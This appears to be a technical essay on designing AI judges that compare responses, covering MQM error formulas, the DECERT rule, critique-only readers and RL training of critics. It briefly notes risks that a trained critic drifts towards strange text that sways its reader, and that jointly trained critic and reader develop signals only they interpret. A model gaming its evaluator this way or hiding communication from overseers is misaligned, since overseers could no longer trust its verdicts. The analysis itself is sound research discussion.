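The comparison somewhat favours the formula. Fernandes and colleagues tried 100 sets of worked examples for AutoMQM and reported the best, while the direct scores came from a prompt without examples. Examples almost never helped direct scoring, though, so leaving them out may have made little difference. For each model, the error-analysis study picked the weight for major errors that gave the best average result. The models asked for a direct score also didn't list errors first, so the benefit could have come from the listing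 rather than the formula.

A test by Zhan and colleagues helps to separate the two. Reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before answering, listed errors in translations from WMT's 2024 test set. Then either the MQM formula or the model itself turned the errors into a score. For QwQ 32B, one of Alibaba's reasoning models, average agreement with human scores was 68.3 with the formula and 68.1 with the model's own scoring, so letting the model weigh its errors brought no improvement. When a second model did the scoring, the results closely matched what that model achieved alone, which left it unclear whether the error lists had contributed anything. The same difficulty arises with learned readers.

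The error lists could be much better. Zhan and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples built from human MQM annotations, each listing the errors and then the score that follows from them. QwQ's agreement rose from 68.3 to 72.2, slightly above the 71.9 of xCOMET, a specialised metric trained on large amounts of human annotation. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 61.1 to 69.8. The largest remaining disagreements with human annotators were over minor errors.

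The 2026 evidence is less encouraging about current models without such training. On the 2023 test set, Almaghout and colleagues found that human annotators' MQM scores agreed significantly better with each other than with the models' scores, except on Chinese–English, where Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as a human. On a 2025 test set where annotators entered scores directly, humans agreed with each other significantly better than with Gemini in 20 of 44 combinations of language pair and domain, and significantly worse in 8. Almost all the agreement levels, including those between humans, fell below the usual threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that computing a score from error counts adds disagreement that direct scoring avoids, but the results can't confirm this because the two test sets also differ in texts, languages and annotators.

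A formula also needs input that a program can parse. Almaghout and colleagues constrained the models' output format but still had to exclude between 1.1% and 7.3% of passages, depending on the test set, because at least one of the four models returned output that didn't parse.

### Error counts and overall impressions

MQM assumes that a translation is as bad as the sum of its errors. Kocmi and colleagues tested a similar assumption with human annotators. In their protocol, Error Span Annotation, annotators mark major and minor errors, then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100 with their marks still in view. Each annotation therefore yields two scores, the one the annotator chose and the one the formula computes from the same marks.

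Two groups evaluated the same English–German translations. Bilingual speakers marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage and gave an average score of 81.8, while translators marked 1.00 errors and gave an average score of 84.5. The penalty computed by the formula was twice as large from the translators' annotations (2.2 points against 1.1), even though the translators scored the translations slightly higher. The relationship between error count and overall opinion evidently differs between people. The averages don't show how closely error counts and scores correlate for any one annotator.

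The overall scores that annotators chose also correlated better than the formula's scores with an independent set of expert MQM annotations, which the study treated as the standard. In the first group, the correlation was 0.227 for the chosen scores and 0.170 for the formula applied to the same group's marks. In the second group, the figures were 0.250 and 0.236. All four correlations are low, and the second gap is small. But the formula did worse in both groups, even though the expert scores also came from counting errors.

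Kocmi and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. First, one mistake can be marked as several errors. In a sentence about entering "the burrata dimension", a translation used the German verb for entering data, which also made the auxiliary verb wrong. The annotator marked both words and gave the sentence 70. Another sentence received 17 for two separate mistranslations, which turned "collards" into cabbages and "chard" into lard. Severity labels may explain part of that difference, but the number of errors does not. Second, the formula ignores length. A passage with two major errors scores −10, and the same passage repeated twice scores −20, although the translation is no worse.

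A formula that only subtracts points would tend to penalise the longer response, because it contains more sentences that could be wrong and gets no credit for what they add. This problem is mild in MQM when two translations of the same source are about equally long, but one chatbot response can be several times longer than another response to the same request. A judge that uses such a formula might therefore replace a bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones.

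### A rule for comparing two responses

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents DECERT (Decision-Certificate Supervision), a rule designed for preference critiques. It treats the critique as an argument for a verdict and tests whether the parts of the argument that survive checking are enough to establish that verdict.

For each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, the critic writes one observation each about responses A and B, then chooses A, B or a tie and gives a reason. An extractor turns the critique into a graph of claims, in which each conclusion points to the claims that support it. The extractor may only organise what the critique contains, not supply missing reasons.

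Let d_k measure how responses A and B compare on criterion k, from −1 (B is better) to +1 (A is better), and let w_k be that criterion's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The overall comparison is the weighted sum of the d_k. A critique may not determine every d_k, so each criterion gets an interval [L_k, U_k] containing all the values compatible with the verified claims. A verified claim that the responses tie on a criterion gives [0, 0]. If the critique has no verified comparison on a criterion, the interval is [−1, 1].

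The rule then takes the least favourable value in every interval. The formulas simplify to:

minimum support for A = Σ w_k L_k

minimum support for B = −Σ w_k U_k

If the first number is above zero, every comparison consistent with the critique favours A. If neither number is above zero, the critique doesn't establish a winner. Suppose the critique establishes that A is well ahead on correctness and somewhat behind on clarity, and doesn't mention completeness.

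| Criterion | Weight | Interval | Worst case for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | [0.6, 0.6] | +0.30 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | [−0.4, −0.4] | −0.12 |
| Completeness | 0.2 | [−1, 1] | −0.20 |
| Total | | | −0.02 |

The minimum support for A is −0.02, so DECERT narrowly fails to establish A. The minimum support for B is much lower, at −0.38. A rule that ignored completeness and rescaled the other weights would give A a lead of 0.225 and declare it the winner. DECERT's rule instead counts the missing criterion's full weight as possible evidence against the verdict. If the critique also included a verified statement that the responses are equally complete, the minimum support for A would rise to 0.18, which is enough to establish A.

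Confirming an error in one response doesn't automatically narrow the interval, because the other response may have a worse error. The critique has to compare the two responses, and the comparison has to follow from the evidence.

DECERT bases only a third of a critique's grade on its support for the verdict. Soundness measures whether the claims are true and the inferences valid. DECERT gives each claim a mark between 0 and 1 for its evidence and another for whether it follows from the claims it depends on, then multiplies the two. A claim can then score no higher than the weakest claim it depends on, and a criterion no higher than its weakest claim. The overall soundness score is the product of the criterion scores, each raised to the power of its weight, so one false claim on a heavily weighted criterion lowers it sharply.

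Coverage measures whether the critique found the issues that matter. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the request and the responses without seeing any critique, lists up to six important issues, and rates each from 1 to 3 for importance. A matching step pairs each issue with at most one of the critique's claims, as in the Qwen team's benchmark. The score is the share of total importance that the critique addresses, reduced where the matching claims are unsound.

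The final grade is the geometric mean of soundness, coverage and decision support, so a zero on any of the three makes the grade zero. Decision support is the minimum support for the verdict, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

One of Sun and colleagues' examples shows why decision support alone isn't enough. The question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly answered 6.62 hours, while response B made a conversion error and answered about five minutes. Two critiques chose A, but one identified the conversion error, while the other called "about 5 minutes" factually correct and preferred A for its presentation and its conventional value for the speed of light. Both received full marks for decision support because their stated conclusions favoured A. The first scored 0.944 on soundness and the second scored 0.232.

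### Training judges with the rule

In DECERT, Sun and colleagues use the grades to choose training examples for a full-access judge, not to issue verdicts by this rule. The trained judge then states its own verdict.

For each of about 12,000 response pairs from HelpSteer3, the collection behind the Qwen team's benchmark, DECERT sampled three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3 8B. It ranked judgments with the correct verdict above those with the wrong one and ordered each group by grade. It used the best judgments as texts to imitate, and paired the best with the worst for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make one text more likely and another less. When all the judgments of a response pair had the correct verdict, outcome-only training would have had nothing to learn from, but DECERT still produced a training pair if the best and worst grades were more than 0.25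 apart. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs came from such cases.

Training raised the share of HelpSteer3 comparisons that a judge gets right in both response orders from 45.2% to 60.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 53.6% to 62.9% for Qwen3 8B. These judges also outperformed judges trained on the same source data with only verdict correctness as the signal, by smaller but consistent margins. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to style, accuracy was 67.0% against 63.3% for Llama and 76.2% against 73.5% for Qwen. On JudgeBench, a set of hard knowledge and reasoning problems, the share right in both orders was 42.6% against 39.1% for Llama and 52.0% against 48.3% for Qwen. The Qwen judge had the best overall results among the open generative judges tested on both benchmarks, though GPT-4o without special training reached 59.8% on JudgeBench.

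The critiques also improved. On the Qwen team's measure of how many human reasons a judge matches, the untrained model scored 0.206. Training without the all-correct pairs raised the score to 0.221, and including them raised it to 0.262. This is more persuasive than a gain on DECERT's own grades, because training used no human explanations. Conclusions that didn't follow from the stated reasons fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, and unsupported generic claims about correctness fell from 35.0% to 25.1%.

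Sun and colleagues also edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the critique changed too. After training, the Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. The share of cases in which it repeated a claim that was no longer true fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. The trained critiques therefore track the responses more closely, but as the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't establish that the critiques reflect how the model reached its decisions.

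Another experiment comes closer to testing the rule itself. The researchers damaged 2,000 judgments in known ways and counted how often each score fell noticeably. When they reversed the verdict and kept the critique, the decision support score fell noticeably in 95.5% of cases and the soundness score in 1.0%. When they replaced the evidence with invented details and kept the conclusions, soundness fell noticeably in 90.5% of cases and decision support in only 19.5%. The rule is good at checking whether the verdict follows from the critique but poor at detecting that the critique is false. The Eiffel Tower example illustrated this same distinction between causal sufficiency and groundedness.

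Missing reasons were harder to detect. When the researchers deleted parts of a critique that supported its verdict, the coverage score fell noticeably in 64.1% of cases and the combined grade in 67.4%. The combined grade also fell in about a fifth of cases where they had only added true but irrelevant details. The list of important issues is a weak point. On 500 comparisons with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini found 29% of the issues people had listed, and 32% of the issues it proposed were on the human lists. GPT-4o found hardly more. Some of the extra issues may be real issues the annotators left out, but a coverage score built on such a list is only approximate.

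A developer could use the rule to give verdicts by choosing whichever response has positive minimum support and abstaining otherwise. The intervals would then depend on verification, which requires access to the responses. As with the filter in MQM-APE, the verdict would follow from the critique alone only after a component had removed the unverified claims, and that component could change the verdict.

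### Ties, silence and fatal faults

Ties are common when a formula adds up a few whole numbers. In the first Error Span Annotation group, an average of 0.45 marks per passage means that at least 55% of passages had no marks, and the formula gives them all the same perfect score. The annotators could still separate such passages with their 0–100 scores. At the other extreme, the −25 floor gives the same score to every translation bad enough to reach it, even if some are much worse than others. A preference judge that must name a winner needs another rule to break these ties, such as a coin toss, and that rule would decide a large share of verdicts without a reason from the critique.

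MQM and DECERT treat a critic's silence in opposite ways. MQM deducts nothing for an error the critic doesn't list, so a careless critic produces excellent scores. Almaghout and colleagues found a severe case of this kind of oversight in scores that models entered directly. About 60% of a set of translations meant for Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human annotators scored these zero, as instructed, but the models, given the same instruction, scored them high because they were otherwise accurate. If a critic's error list also omitted the dialect problem, the MQM formula would subtract nothing for it.

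DECERT's worst-case reading avoids that problem, but its formula treats ties and omissions very differently, even though the prompt lets the critic use either when the responses don't differ on a criterion. In the earlier example, A would be established if the critic marked completeness as a tie, but not if it omitted completeness. Requiring an entry for every criterion would fix this, though critics might then write "tie" for criteria they haven't checked.

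Adding up criteria also fails when one fault makes the others irrelevant. For programming and science questions, DECERT gives correctness a weight of 0.40, instruction following 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose A's program works and B's crashes, but B follows the instructions more closely, covers more cases and has a clearer explanation. On the simple scale where each criterion goes wholly to one side, A gains 0.40 and B gains 0.60, so the rule establishes B, though most users would want the program that runs. A critique that reported only the crash wouldn't establish A either, since 0.40 − 0.60 is −0.20. MQM handles such cases with critical errors, each worth five major ones, so the verdict again depends on a severity label.

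No single set of weights suits every request. Sun and colleagues vary theirs by domain, so the consistency of a response's language counts for 0.20 in multilingual tasks and isn't a criterion elsewhere. Requests within a domain vary much more than that. In the advertising case from the Qwen team's benchmark, breaking the 100-character limit could make the copy unusable, whereas a request for "about 100 words" allows a small excess. If the critic sets the weights for each request, it gains a second way to choose the winner. It would be safer to have another model set them from the request before any response is available. The responses would still affect the verdict only through the critique, but someone would have to check that the weights were sensible. A learned reader can make these adjustments without explicit weights, but nobody can verify that step by arithmetic.

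## Verdicts given by a separate model that reads the critique

In the learned version of the design, a second language model, the reader, replaces the formula. In the advertising example, the critic receives the request and both responses and writes something like "A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and breaks the 100-character limit. B leaves out the idea of playing in advance." The reader then receives a fresh input containing this critique and the question of which response is better, but neither response. It computes a probability for each possible next word. Rescaling the probabilities of "A" and "B" to add up to 1 gives the probability that A is better, say 0.1.

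A search of research papers up to late 2026 found no preference judge trained this way, though companies may have unpublished ones. The evidence comes instead from measurements on ordinary judges and from other tasks, where researchers have built the same arrangement since 2018.

### Reading a verdict off an ordinary judge's critique

*PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark by Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), is the closest work on preferences. Twelve models compared 2,205 response pairs in seven languages on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness. In some runs, the models wrote a reason before each verdict of A, B or tie. A language-inference model then inferred, from the written reason alone, which verdict it supported. Together, the judge and the inference model work as a critique-only judge, although they were not trained as one.

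The verdict that the inference model drew from the critique matched the judge's own in 60–87% of cases, depending on the judge, and the human annotator's preference in 42–58%. These figures give A, B and tie equal weight, so guessing would score about 33%. They exclude Yoruba, where the inference model was unreliable. When the model read reasons written by the human annotators, it recovered their preference 82.7% of the time, so some of the mismatches came from its own errors.

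Mikhailov and colleagues also asked people to infer verdicts from critiques in three languages, without seeing the request or the responses. These readers recovered the annotator's preference from 99% of the human-written reasons. When a judge's verdict was wrong, they recovered that wrong verdict from 87% of its critiques and the right one from 2%. The inference model's figures on the same critiques were 70% and 14%. A competent reader therefore usually reproduces the judge's mistakes, and the inference model's extra correct answers look like misreadings that happened to be right. People and the inference model agreed on only 72% of the 390 judge critiques in this test, so the choice of reader can change many verdicts.

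A less closely related method replaces the critique with a list of scores. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 42 tasks, such as predicting which papers win prizes. A language model scored each text on written criteria, and a second model learned to predict the preference from those scores and the output of small checking programs. Another model was also given the text itself. The researchers estimate that at least 85% of preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law can be put into words, compared with 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. A free-text critic could do better, because it can mention a merit that no fixed list of criteria includes.

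Spangher and colleagues expect such gaps on theoretical grounds. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a critique produced from the responses can't contain more information about the right verdict than the request and responses do. An ideal full-access judge would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for real models, and a weak reader may do better with a strong model's critique than with the responses.

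### Explaining first and predicting second

The oldest free-text version comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), rules it out or does neither. These three labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers explain the labels in SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 such pairs. In one pair, the premise describes an adult holding a stick, and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands.

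Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write an explanation from a sentence pair and, separately, another to predict the label from an explanation alone. The label predictor was right 96.8% of the time when given human explanations and 81.7% of the time when given the first network's explanations. An ordinary classifier that saw the sentences was right 84.0% of the time.

So the predictor worked well, and most of the errors came from the writing. But 96.8% is not a realistic target for a better writer, because the crowd workers knew the correct label before writing.

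The pipeline's explanations also seemed better. Among the first 100 test pairs, its explanations were correct in 64% of the cases where its label was correct, against 35% for a network that predicted the label from the sentences and then explained it. Part of that difference arises because Camburu and colleagues selected the pipeline's writer for the quality of its text and the other network for the accuracy of its labels. The pipeline that scored 64% also used a stronger writer. With a plainer writer, the figure was 50%.

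An explanation can be correct without determining the label. "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A critique can have the same defect. "Response A is much shorter" counts for or against A depending on the request.

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, doubted that predicting a label from an explanation makes the explanation the reason for the label. Besides the worry that the model writing the explanation has already decided on a label, they pointed out that human explanations of different labels tend to take different forms. For instance, explanations of neutral pairs often took the form "Just because X doesn't mean Y". Camburu and colleagues had filtered out the least informative of these, but a predictor could still learn to infer the label from the form and ignore the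 content.

NILE uses three models, each trained to argue for one label (entailment, contradiction or neutral). For every sentence pair, each model writes its case, and a separate model chooses among the three. The equivalent for a judge would be a critic that writes the best case for A and the best case for B, without having to favour either.

The reader then has to tell a good case from a bad one, which is harder for response pairs than for the sentences NILE handles. Kumar and Talukdar's example of a bad case is "A dog is a cat", which any reader can reject. But if a critique falsely claims that response B gives 1899 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, the claim looks as plausible as a true one to a reader that sees only the critique.

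Kumar and Talukdar trained several versions on SNLI and tested them, without further training, on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from other kinds of text. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

| What the label predictor sees | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| The sentences only (ordinary classifier) | 91.5 | 79.3 |
| One explanation (Camburu and colleagues' design, rebuilt) | 86.2 | 56.1 |
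| Three explanations, each scored alone | 84.1 | 55.0 |
| Three explanations, read together | 88.1 | 61.3 |

The best explanation-only version lost about 3 points on familiar text (SNLI) and 18 on unfamiliar text (MNLI). The models that wrote its explanations did much worse on the unfamiliar text. In the first 100 cases of each set, it gave a correct label with a correct explanation 78 times on SNLI and 43 times on MNLI. AI judges constantly receive unfamiliar requests, so the MNLI results are probably more relevant to them, although the explanation writers were versions of GPT-2 and current models generalise far better.

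### The objection from reasoning tasks

Wiegreffe and colleagues argued that such pipelines suit tasks where the evidence is in the text and do poorly on tasks that need reasoning. They fine-tuned 220-million-parameter T5 models on SNLI and two sets of commonsense questions. The pipeline used two of these models, one to write the explanation and one to answer from it. For the commonsense questions, the second model also received the answer options.

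| Percentage correct | SNLI | Commonsense, 3 options | Commonsense, 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | 91.0 | 69.2 | 61.8 |
| One model gives answer and explanation | 90.8 | 64.8 | 55.6 |
| Pipeline, answering from the explanation | 89.1 | 53.5 | 45.5 |
| Same answering model, human explanations | 97.7 | 84.8 | 68.6 |

On the commonsense questions, the pipeline scored about 16 points lower than the ordinary model. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the gap to both poor explanations and the missing question. They also gave the pipeline's explanations to a model that could see the question, so the two causes can be separated. That model scored about 57% on the three-option set, so restoring the question recovered fewer than 4 of the 16 points. The pattern was the same on the five-option set.

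Most of the loss, then, came from explanations so poor that they misled a model that was also given the question. That model was trained on human explanations, which usually support the right answer, so it had few examples from which to learn to discount a misleading one. The model that generated the explanations had fewer than 10,000 training explanations for each commonsense dataset, compared with nearly 550,000 for SNLI.

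This weakens the objection to withholding the input but strengthens the objection to how the writer was trained. The writer learned only to imitate human explanations, and its training ignored whether the answering model then got the answer right. Developers can deal with a bad explanation by giving the answering model the input again, or by training the writer on whether the answering model succeeds.

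### Giving the reader its input back

In *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a frozen model with 20 billion parameters writes one explanation for each answer option, from a prompt with seven examples. A much smaller model takes the question, the options and one explanation at a time, and scores the option that explanation was written for.

To make the small model depend on the explanations, PINTO adds a second term to its training. The explanation is either hidden or has 30% of its tokens replaced at random, and the target becomes

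(1 − ε) × (the correct answer) + ε × (equal chances for every option)

where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. The model thus learns to be less certain when the explanation is missing or garbled.

PINTO was 2–3 points more accurate than the same small model without explanations on each of four question sets. But it depended only slightly on the explanations. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with explanations written for a different question, keeping the answer options, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on one set and 1.6 on another. Without the special training, it fell by 0.9 and 0.4 points, so the training made the drop about three to four times as large.

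Kumar and Talukdar found something similar in a version of NILE that saw the sentences as well as the explanations. They replaced each explanation with a random one that argued for the same label but about other sentences, and accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. The model had apparently learned to recognise which label an explanation was for and then to check the sentences itself. After they retrained it to score matching explanations above mismatched ones, the same swap brought accuracy down to 35.3%, close to guessing. Training can evidently make a model depend strongly on the explanation, but someone has to think of each shortcut and train against it, whereas withholding the input prevents them all.

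Ordinary judges that write a critique first don't have even this protection. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes Con-J, a judge that writes a rationale and then names the better answer. The paper writes the probability of its verdict v as P(v | r, p), where r is the rationale and p is the prompt, which contains the question and both answers. Because the verdict depends on p as well as r, the answers can affect it directly, as they can in every full-access judge, so Con-J lacks causal sufficiency.

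Ye and colleagues sampled some of Con-J's training judgments freely. For others, they told the model which answer was better, sometimes falsely, and had it write a judgment to match. They then trained the model to prefer the judgments with the correct verdict, including those whose reasons had been written to fit a given verdict.

More recent work improves the critique but still lets the judge base its verdict directly on the responses. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) adds a helper that lists the points a good critique of a given pair should cover and marks each as matched, missing or incorrect. If the counts are m, u and e respectively, the critique scores 2m / (2m + u + 2e), so an incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one. The judge receives no reward for a wrong verdict, and 1 plus a bonus proportional to this score for a right one. After training, the judge works without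 the helper and sees both responses when it gives its verdict.

Some models that read critiques also see the responses, so they aren't readers in the sense used here. *ReflectRM* (2026) prompts a model to choose which of two critiques is more accurate and better reasoned, and gives it the conversation and both responses. The model needs the responses to check the critiques' accuracy.

### Training the critic through the reader

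The other remedy keeps the responses hidden and rewards the critic when the reader reaches the right verdict. With v* for the reference verdict, the general objective is to maximise

E[ log h(v* | c) ] − β · KL(critic ‖ original critic)

where E is the average over critiques c sampled from the critic. The first term is zero if the reader is certain of the right verdict, −0.69 if it is undecided and −2.30 if it gives the right verdict a probability of only 0.1. The KL term measures how far the critic's writing probabilities have moved from those it had before training, and β sets the price of moving. Without that penalty, the critic could drift towards strange text that happens to sway the reader.

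The logarithm has a convenient property. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so

E[ log h(v* | c) ] ≤ log P(v* | x, yA, yB)

The right-hand side is the log-probability that the whole system gives the correct verdict. Raising the first term therefore raises a lower bound on this log-probability.

Ordinary neural-network training can't do this alone, for the same reason that Lei and colleagues had no direct gradient for their word selector. A tiny change in the critic's weights slightly changes the probability of each word, but the reader receives only the words drawn, so the gradient of the error can't pass back through the text to those weights. Ordinary training does work for the reader, because the critique is its input.

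Reinforcement learning, for instance with GRPO, gets round the gap by treating the reader's output as a score. Leaving out GRPO's division by the group's spread, the update is

gradient = E[ (log h(v* | c) − b) · ∇ log critic(c | x, yA, yB) ]

Here b is the group's average reward, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the critic's weights. The KL penalty adds another term. The calculation for four critiques of one pair might go as follows.

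| Reader's probability for the right verdict | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | +0.61 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | +0.49 |
| 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.90 |

A reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one would give the top two critiques the same score, and would do the same for the bottom two. The alternative is to train the writer and the reader separately, which avoids the problem. Camburu et al. and Kumar and Talukdar did this, training the writer to imitate human explanations.

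Researchers already train critics based on what another model does with their critiques, but that model revises answers instead of choosing between them. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), a critic writes several critiques of a response, a second model produces several revisions from each critique, and the critic's reward depends on whether the revisions are preferable to the original. *Critique-RL* (2025) keeps the second model fixed while the critic learns, and the trained critic can then work with stronger models. Neither system is critique-only, because the revising model also sees the original response.

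The objective improves on the usual reward for full-access judges by penalizing vague critiques. A critique that leaves the reader undecided gets a reward of −0.69 even if the critic's own preference was correct, so the critic has to write something that persuades the reader. But the reward still depends only on the verdict. If A is the reference choice, the false sentence about 1899 gets the same reward as an equally persuasive true criticism of B.

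### Choices in building the reader

A developer can use a frozen general-purpose model as the reader, train one in advance on human critiques, or train it along with the critic. A frozen reader processes the critique as ordinary English, which pushes the critic towards text that other readers can also follow, but it may weigh faults differently from the annotators whose preferences the system is meant to predict. Training the reader on human critiques and their verdicts, such as those in HelpSteer3, would correct that, though the reader could end up accepting critiques as readily as the one in Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiment. Joint training should fit the reader best to this particular critic, but the two models could develop signals that only they can interpret. FRESH avoids this danger by training its parts separately. Replacing a jointly trained reader with an unrelated model and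 counting the changed verdicts would give some indication of whether such signals have developed.

The critic and the reader can be the same model, called twice with different inputs. This saves memory and preserves causal sufficiency, provided that the second call processes the critique's text from scratch. Language models usually store their internal calculations for each word to avoid repeating them. The stored calculations for the critique contain information about the responses, so reusing them can pass that information to the reader even if the responses themselves have been deleted. Sharing weights also has subtler drawbacks. Training the reader changes the critic, and any quirk in how the model associates words with verdicts will be present in both.

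Showing the reader the request departs less from a critique-only verdict than showing it the responses. The verdict becomes h(v | x, c), and for a given request the responses can still affect it only through the critique. The request gives the reader the context to judge whether "much shorter" is praise, and helps it catch some of the critic's mistakes. If the critic marks A down for answering 1889, a reader with the correct opening date for the Eiffel Tower can overrule that criticism. The verdict then depends partly on the reader's own knowledge, which is not in the critique, so anyone auditing the system has to treat the request as part of the explanation.

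The names of the responses matter because models may favour one label or position regardless of content. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their full-access judges chose whichever response came first, in both orders, in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. To cancel a reader's preference for a letter, the system can exchange "A" and "B" throughout the critique, run the reader again and average:

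P(A is better) = ½ · [ h(A | c) + h(B | c with names exchanged) ]

If the reader gives a response 0.80 when it is called A and 0.70 when it is called B, the averaged score is 0.75. Assigning the names at random during training also reduces the reader's bias toward either name, with less computation. Neither step corrects a bias in the critic caused by the order in which it saw the responses. Correcting that bias requires a second critique, written with the responses in the opposite order.

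Finally, the critic can write about both responses together or about each alone. With separate critiques cA and cB, the reader gives each a score s, and

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(cB) − s(cA)))

A critic that sees one response at a time can't be biased by their order, and it can't slant its critique towards a winner because it hasn't seen the other response. It also can't point out that one response covers something the other misses, or apply one standard to both. The evidence on how much this limitation matters is indirect. Ye and colleagues trained conventional reward models, which output a score without a critique, and found no significant difference between scoring answers singly and in pairs. In NILE, though, the model that read all three explanations together beat the one that scored each alone by 4 points. A compromise would be to write the critiques separately and give both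 to the reader model at once so that it can compare them.

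## How much accuracy is lost

By the data processing inequality, an ideal reader can at best match an ideal full-access judge, which could always write the same critique and apply the same reader. An ideal predictor always names the more probable verdict, so its accuracy is the average probability of that verdict, and the limit on the reader can be written as

E[ max_v P(v* = v | c) ] ≤ E[ max_v P(v* = v | x, yA, yB) ]

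The reference verdict v* stays uncertain even with everything in view because annotators disagree.

Suppose a critic writes "A is more detailed" about two equally common kinds of pair. In the first, the user wanted an overview, and annotators prefer A 90% of the time. In the second, the user wanted a one-line answer, and annotators prefer A only 20% of the time. A predictor that sees the whole pair can choose A in the first kind and B in the second, and is right 85% of the time. A reader who sees only the critique can't tell the two kinds apart, so the reader's best policy is to always choose A, which is right 55% of the time. If the critic also reported what the user wanted, the reader could be right 85% of the time too.

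The inequality sets no minimum loss. If the critic always picked the more probable verdict, a critique consisting only of "A is better" would lose no accuracy, though it would give no reason for the verdict. A real system's loss depends on what its critic leaves out and what its reader misinterprets.

### Why real models can depart from the theory

An ideal predictor would use everything in its input, but a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a judge that names a winner immediately has only the computation it did while reading. Writing a 200-token critique gives the model 200 more passes through its network, each able to build on the words already written. A critique-only judge can therefore beat a full-access judge that answers immediately. This may partly explain why scores computed from error lists ranked translation systems better than direct scores. But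 a full-access judge that writes a critique first gets the same extra computation, so only a comparison with that judge isolates the effect of hiding the responses.

Writing a reason before the verdict doesn't reliably make judges more accurate. Mikhailov and colleagues tested their twelve judges with and without written reasons, using an F1 score to measure agreement with human preferences. When the judges assessed one criterion per call, asking for reasons lowered the score by 1.5 points on average, and by as much as 4.6 points on truthfulness. When they assessed all five criteria together, asking for reasons raised the score by 1.4 points. Three weak judges account for that whole rise, while six of the other nine got worse. The three weak judges also produced readable verdicts more often when they wrote reasons.

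Real models also depart from the theory because they give length, position and formatting more weight than an ideal predictor would. A judge that sees only the critique can't directly favour a response for its bullet points, but the critic can still pass on that bias.

### Omission by the critic and error by the reader

In a hypothetical test, a critique-only judge compares 100 pairs of responses. In 80 of them, the critique names the difference that decides which response is better, and the reader interprets it correctly 95% of the time. In the other 20, the critique omits that difference and the reader guesses.

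| Critique | Pairs | Reader's accuracy | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the decisive difference | 80 | 95% | 76 |
| Omits it | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 86 |

Of the 14 wrong verdicts, 10 come from the critic's omissions and 4 from the reader's errors. A perfect reader would raise accuracy to 90%, while a perfect critic would raise it to 95%. In general, if the critic names the decisive difference in a share p of pairs and the reader interprets it correctly with probability r, accuracy is

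p × r + (1 − p) × ½

A judge with full access to the responses might have missed the same differences, so these 14 errors can't all be attributed to hiding the responses. If that judge scored 90% on the same pairs, hiding the responses would have lowered accuracy by 4 points.

The calculation also assumes that a critique without the decisive difference doesn't mislead the reader. Suppose that 8 of the 20 critiques instead give a false reason for choosing the worse response, like the invented date in the Eiffel Tower example. The reader follows these 95% of the time, so it gets only 0.4 of the 8 right, compared with the 4 it would get right by guessing. Total accuracy falls to 76 + 6 + 0.4, or 82.4%.

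A developer can separate the writer's errors from the reader's by giving the reader critiques that people wrote with the right verdict in mind. Any remaining errors are mostly the reader's. In the sentence-pair experiments by Camburu and colleagues, this test showed that most of the errors came from the writer. The losses that Wiegreffe and colleagues found on commonsense questions also came mainly from poor explanations.

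### Answering from reasoning alone

No trained critique-only judge is available to measure, so the closest comparison comes from question answering. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions from its own written reasoning. The figures here come from the paper's 2026 version. The model reads the question and writes its reasoning, with a limit of 50 to 150 tokens depending on the task. The same model then receives the reasoning without the question and predicts the answer.

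The reward for a piece of reasoning is

reward = log P(correct answer | reasoning) − log P′(correct answer | original model's reasoning)

where P is the model in training and P′ is a frozen copy of the original, which reads reasoning that it wrote itself. If the new reasoning gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the original model's reasoning gives it 0.2, the reward is 1.39. Training uses a version of GRPO with a KL penalty. Because the writer and the reader share weights, it also improves the reading step directly.

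Viteri and colleagues trained a second version with the same settings, except that the question stayed in view when the model answered. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Before training | Reasoning only | Question in view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 | −6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 | +1.3 |
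| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 | −13.2 |
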